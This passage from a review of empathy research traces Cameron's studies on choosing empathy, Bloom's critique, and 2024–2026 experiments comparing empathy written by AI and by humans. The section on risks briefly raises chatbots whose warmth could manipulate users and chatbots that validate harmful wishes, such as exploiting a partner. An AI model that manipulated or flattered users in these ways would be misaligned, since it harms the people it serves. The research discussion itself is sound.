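The benefits people expect from empathy can affect whether they choose it, even when the effort is the same. Hu, Zheng and Huang compared lonely and non-lonely participants in *Absence and Presence of Human Interaction* (2020). The two groups rated empathizing as almost equally mentally demanding, but the lonely participants expected much more social support from the people they chose to empathize with. The researchers had predicted that lonely people would choose empathy more often because they expected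 this support, not because they found empathizing less demanding.

The theory is so flexible that it risks explaining any result. If someone chooses empathy despite large drawbacks, a researcher can always suppose a hidden benefit. The theory becomes testable only when researchers change a drawback or benefit and predict the result beforehand. Payment and feedback about skill passed this kind of test, but the appeal to moral reputation did not.

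### Is empathy a poor moral guide?

The psychologist Paul Bloom, who later wrote with Cameron and Inzlicht about AI, made the best-known case against empathy in *Against Empathy* (2016). He objects to experience sharing, which he compares to a spotlight that shows a few people vividly and leaves everyone else in the dark. People feel more easily for those who are nearby, attractive or similar to themselves, and they cannot feel a thousand times as much for a thousand victims as for one.

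Bloom argues that this leads to bad decisions. If a vaccine makes one child seriously ill, people may feel so strongly for her that they want to stop the program, even if a dozen other children would die without it. Nobody can empathize with those children because nobody knows yet who they will be. Bloom also cites an experiment by Batson in which people who imagined a sick girl's feelings were more willing to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. He would rather people relied on compassion, guided by reasoning about what does the most good.

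Cameron, Inzlicht and Cunningham replied to earlier versions of this argument in their 2015 essay. They accepted that people's empathy is often too narrow, but argued that people choose how far to extend it and that the narrowness is not built into empathy itself. *Empathy at the Gates* (2022) likewise argues that shifts in incentives may cause empathy's biases, and that it is premature to discard empathy if people can shape it toward better ends. In Neuroscience News' *Empathy often avoided because of mental effort*, Cameron said that changing people's motivation could encourage them to reach out to immigrants, refugees and disaster victims.

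The card experiments support only part of this reply. They show that people often decline to empathize when they could, so a lack of empathy isn't always a lack of ability. But being able to avoid empathy doesn't mean that people can always empathize more when they want to.

The feedback and payment experiments are better evidence, because they increased how often people chose empathy. But people who choose more empathy may not feel much more. When participants in the 2019 paper chose to empathize with a refugee child for ten seconds instead of three, they rated themselves only slightly more upset (6.05 against 5.88 on a nine-point scale). People who chose the longer option more often were also willing to give more to a children's charity, but the donation was hypothetical, and generous people may be more willing to do both.

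More empathy would not necessarily be fairer, either. If confidence makes people 20% more willing to empathize with everyone, their own group keeps its advantage. To answer Bloom, researchers need to show that the gap between groups shrinks. The John Templeton Foundation funded Cameron to test part of this: whether people who believe they are skilled at empathy become more willing to empathize with outsiders. The plans also included a chance for participants to help someone who claimed to feel ill, and several weeks of daily smartphone surveys that could show whether any change lasts.

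People's moral beliefs may help. University at Albany's *Psychology research finds we don't empathize with others equally* (2020) describes research by Brendan Gaesser and colleagues in which most people thought they should empathize with others equally, though they did not always do so. Someone who accepts that goal might welcome help reaching it. Still, agreeing with a principle is easier than acting on it, and Ferguson's appeal to moral character did not persuade people.

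Scheffer's experiments suggest that people avoid compassion for strangers too, so replacing empathy with compassion, as Bloom proposes, would not remove the need to make people willing to feel it. But the evidence that empathy is a choice does not answer Bloom's objection about fairness. Even if people could direct their empathy wherever they wished, they would still have to decide who should receive it, and a strong feeling for one child does not show them how many other children need help. Cameron's side can still say that empathy may give people a reason to act once they have worked out whom to help.

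## What has Cameron found and argued about empathy from AI?

After years of studying why people give or withhold empathy, Cameron began to study what they get from receiving it. Chatbots can produce sympathetic text at any hour and for any number of people, without the effort empathy takes from a person. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) is about how AI's expressions of empathy make people feel, rather than whether AI can empathize. Their coauthors were Bloom, whose case against empathy Cameron and Inzlicht had disputed, and the philosopher Jason D'Cruz.

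They argued that a message that makes someone feel understood and cared for may help that person regardless of what produced it. Health professionals had already rated ChatGPT's answers to medical questions as more empathic than physicians' answers. Other research suggested that people confide more readily in a virtual agent because they worry less about being judged, and that they feel as good afterwards as if they had confided in a person.

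The four also gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic empathy experiments. Its replies were as warm to strangers as to anyone else, did not become less empathic over time and did not favor one ethnic or religious group. It also declined to put a person it had sympathized with ahead of others, whereas some of Batson's participants did so for the sick girl. The tests were informal, though, and ChatGPT's training data may have included the published experiments.

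Much of the article is about risks. The authors consider it dishonest to hide that a machine wrote the message. They worry that people used to tireless sympathy may find their friends' more limited efforts disappointing, and so become lonelier. People might also let AI do their empathizing and lose the skill, much as drivers who rely on GPS may forget how to find their way. A company could use a chatbot's warmth to manipulate its users. And a chatbot that sympathizes with everything may encourage harmful conduct, for example by validating someone's wish to exploit a partner.

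Inzlicht (2024) later admitted in *The Anti-Anti Approach* that the article's title was clickbait. He described the article as mainly a defense of AI against criticisms that he and his co-authors thought "missed the mark", above all those of Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

### Perry's argument about cost

Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, gave two reasons why people value an empathic message less once they learn that AI wrote it. They can no longer believe that anyone shares their pain or joy. They also know that the message took no sacrifice. A tired friend who listens for an hour shows that the other person matters to her, because she could have kept that time and energy for herself. AI, Perry wrote, "entails no emotional or time cost". Cameron's research supports one premise of this argument, since his participants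 found empathy effortful.

The philosophers Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, replied that attitudes toward AI can change, and that the value of empathy does not depend only on what the recipient believes. A parent's empathy, for example, is still valuable if the child doubts that it is genuine. But the parent does care, so the example does not show that empathy is as valuable when nobody cares. They also suggested that an AI devoted to a single user could make them feel uniquely important, which today's general chatbots do not.

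Another objection is that AI empathy is deceptive. Wenger and his co-authors attribute this view to a 2024 article by Shteynberg and colleagues, "Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?" Cameron's group agrees that users should know when they are talking to a machine. Disclosure addresses only part of the objection, because a clearly labeled chatbot can still write "I'm heartbroken for you". Inzlicht and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT used such language while stating that it could not share feelings as humans do, and they left open how much these disclaimers matter.

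### The AI empathy choice paradox

Most earlier studies had assigned people to receive either a human or an AI response. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) adapted the empathy selection task, in which participants choose whether to give empathy, so that they chose whom to receive it from.

In the first study, a participant imagines herself in 20 painful situations. In one, she goes to see her father to tell him how much she cares about him, but finds an ambulance outside and learns that he has died in his sleep. For each situation, she writes three words about how she feels, then picks a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". She reads a response that actually comes from the source she picked, and rates how far she agrees with statements such as "Reading this response makes me feel comforted".

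The second study repeated this with students. The third used human responses from a set in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025). The set included responses from trained crisis responders and the best-rated ones from ordinary people.

In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and said for each whether they wanted a human or an AI to respond. They knew they would later receive responses to two of them. For each participant, the researchers randomly picked one situation where the choice was a human and one where it was AI, or only one situation if the participant had always chosen the same source.

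| Study | Participants | Human writers | Human chosen | AI's lead in empathy | AI's lead in feeling heard | AI's lead in perceived effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online | Five student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (one combined score) | – | 0.61 |
| 2 | 196 students | Five student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 195 students | Crisis responders and highly rated writers | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
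| 4 | 148 online | Online participants, one response each | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

In all four studies, participants chose humans more often but rated the AI's responses higher, a pattern that Wenger and colleagues call the AI empathy choice paradox. The leads are given in points, on a seven-point scale for empathy and feeling heard and a five-point scale for effort.

The preference for humans was modest. A 57% share is close to an even split, and some participants may have tried both decks out of curiosity. Preferences also varied, with about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies choosing AI most of the time.

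The AI's lead was much smaller in the third study, probably because the human responses were better. It was also small in the fourth, where the writers were ordinary people recruited online. Fatigue may help explain the difference, since each research assistant in the first two studies wrote 40 responses to imaginary people, while each writer in the fourth wrote one response to a real person. If so, the largest leads partly reflect how tiring it is for people to write many sympathetic messages. AI has a real advantage in that task, but this doesn't show that it would do better than a person comforting one friend.

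The preference may also have little to do with empathy. Other studies have found that people are reluctant to take advice from AI on dating, moral dilemmas and social problems, and Wenger and colleagues accept that their result may reflect this wider aversion.

### What the ratings leave open

Participants rated only responses from the source they had picked. Someone might turn to AI about a quarrel at work and to a person about a death in the family. If the quarrel is easier to respond to well, the AI will get higher ratings even if it is no better at comforting people.

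In two of the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a human or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, so many did not get their choice. Participants rated AI support as better than human support only if they had chosen AI.

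Wenger told Penn State in October 2026 that AI empathy may be most useful when no human is available. But many people in that situation would prefer a human, and in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who preferred a human but got AI did not rate the AI as better than a human partner. AI could still help them, since the experiments did not compare it with having nobody to talk to.

Shi and colleagues also found that people's expectations likely influenced their choices. Before the conversation, people expected a human to be more supportive than an AI but also more judgmental, and both beliefs helped predict whom they chose. The paradox may therefore come partly from a gap between expectation and experience, since someone can choose a human because she expects better support and still rate an AI response highly once she has read it.

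The human responders in Wenger's studies were strangers to the people they wrote to. A friend may write less polished sentences but know why a particular loss hurts. The questions were also mostly about positive reactions, so people could have found the AI's responses eerie without the studies detecting it. The AI did not consistently do better than high-quality human responses on authenticity or on how connected people felt to the responder. The AI responses came from GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, so the size of the AI's lead may be different for current systems. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the next.

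### Does effort explain the value of empathy?

Participants found responses more empathetic when they thought the responses had taken more effort, which supports part of Perry's argument. In the second study, each additional point of perceived effort was associated with an empathy rating 1.00 point higher for human responses and 0.59 points higher for AI responses. However, participants may have assumed that responses they already liked had taken more effort, so perceived effort may not have caused the higher ratings.

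In every study, participants thought the AI's responses had taken more effort than the human ones, so the results do not support the assumption that people see human empathy as more effortful. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered as if the AI were a person, or may not have considered that writing takes it no effort. If participants were judging how careful and detailed the text looked, their answers are weak evidence about sacrifice, the subject of Perry's argument.

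Perry later tested effort more directly in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), with experiments that varied how much effort the storyteller and the responder made. Perceived human effort strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support people felt. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry also argues that receiving genuine empathy is a sign that the other person may be close to the recipient and stand by her later, and that a message from AI is a much weaker sign of this.

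Wenger's studies could hardly test that idea, because participants had no reason to expect to ever meet the strangers who wrote to them. Participants still preferred humans. Either people carry over a habit from ordinary relationships, where empathy predicts future support, or they want something from a human response that is unrelated to future support.

### How much does an AI label matter?

Perry and Inzlicht now agree on much of the evidence. Their 2026 review with Ong and Goldenberg, *AI-Generated Empathy*, concludes that people rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but rate the same text lower when they think AI wrote it. It also finds that people still prefer human empathy, sometimes even when they have to wait for it.

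Rubin, Li and colleagues' *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants received AI-written responses, and those who were told that a human had written the responses found them more empathic. The difference seemed to come more from whether people felt that the writer shared their feelings and cared about them than from whether they felt understood. According to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), some participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human response when a chatbot could have answered at once.

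Newer evidence suggests the penalty is sometimes small. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked 641 people to rate relationship advice. On a five-point quality scale, AI-written advice scored 4.13 when labeled as human and 3.91 when labeled as AI, a difference too small to meet the team's strict standard of significance. Even when correctly labeled, AI advice scored higher than human advice labeled as human (3.64). But it was not rated clearly higher on whether the author seemed to share the person's feelings.

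These participants were judging advice meant for somebody else. A label may matter more to someone who has just described her own troubles and wants to know whether anyone cares. In an earlier study of people who received responses about their own situations, the penalty cancelled the AI's lead when the labels were accurate. Wenger's fourth study also used accurate labels and real situations, but the AI kept a small lead, perhaps because the participants had chosen AI for those situations.

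Some critics think the ratings reveal little about AI. Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, compares AI empathy to the wisdom of crowds. The average of many people's guesses is often better than most of the individual guesses, and a language model combines the words of many people who have comforted others. This may explain why the model's text is good, but it is consistent with Cameron's view that the text can make someone feel better.

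### Will AI make people less kind?

Cameron warned in a 2024 article that people might leave empathy to machines. Shastry, Fernandes and Gray go further in *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness*. They argue that people will stop asking each other for sympathy, because asking a friend can feel like an imposition and may bring unwanted advice, while AI is always available and never complains. Their friends will be glad to avoid an uncomfortable task. Shastry, Fernandes and Gray predict that the kindness that comes from exchanging empathy will then disappear, unless people use AI only to strengthen human empathy.

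People avoided empathy in Cameron's card experiments, which makes the claim about friends plausible. But they avoid it less with people they love, and most requests for sympathy arise in those relationships.

Some evidence now supports the part about people who seek empathy. In a 28-day study with 981 participants, which Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, daily conversations with an AI shifted people's preferences from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations became personal. In experiments, they also found that a single conversation made people more willing to choose AI again, even if they had originally wanted a human. The preference for humans in Wenger's studies may therefore weaken as people gain experience with AI. However, these are stated preferences and do not show that anyone confided less in friends.

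In *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, Ong warned that constant validation from agreeable chatbots can be harmful and that people need to hear disagreement from others. The article also describes a more hopeful use of AI, in which volunteers on a mental health platform received AI suggestions for improving their messages. Readers often rated the resulting messages as more empathic than messages people wrote without help.

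### Cameron's position in 2026

Cameron does not recommend replacing human empathy with empathy from AI, but he does not dismiss AI empathy either. In an October 2026 interview with Penn State, he said that most people do not seem to want empathy from AI, though some do. He had not found that frequent users of AI were more willing to choose AI empathy. This seems to conflict with the results from Shi and colleagues, though people can use AI every day for coding or email without discussing their feelings with it.

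He also said that people might accept less skillful empathy from a best friend because the friend knows them and has chosen to be with them. He considers it an open question whether they would still choose the friend when they need support immediately. He thinks researchers should take seriously what people report about their own experience, including when they find AI empathy valuable. Wenger stressed that AI could supplement human empathy when no person is available, and wondered how the results would change for someone with a long-term AI friend or therapist.

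Cameron suggested that AI might guide him when he is too tired to write another condolence message. This could help the writer, but Rubin and colleagues found that the more people suspected AI had edited a supposedly human response, the less they valued it. A mourner who recognizes a chatbot's style may conclude that the sender did not care enough to find his own words.

In a chapter on the dispute, Wenger, Cameron, Orlandi and Inzlicht argue that neither human nor AI empathy is always better. They say critics pick out strengths of human empathy, such as effort and selectivity, and treat them as decisive in every case. They would rather ask what a particular person needs in a particular situation. Someone ashamed of a mistake may want a listener who will not judge her, while someone who feels abandoned may need evidence that another person chose to spend time with her.

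The chapter is part of *Empathy and Artificial Intelligence*, a volume Cameron edited with Perry, which Cambridge University Press scheduled for September 2026. Its 27 chapters include both sides of the debate. Bloom contributed one called "Get real", and Perry and Zaki argue in another that humans and AI may meet different needs for empathy. The Consortium on Moral Decision-Making held conferences on AI in April 2024 and June 2026.

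Cameron also studies whether people choose to empathize with machines. A machine's lack of feelings is less of an obstacle here, since people can pity a robot that feels nothing, just as they cry over characters in films. One part of the volume deals with robots, including whether having a body affects how much empathy people feel for them. Wagner, the engineer who shared Cameron's 2021 grant, and Colin Holbrook wrote a chapter about robots that guide people out of buildings in an emergency. They consider whether people's decision to trust such a robot with their lives depends partly on a social bond with it.
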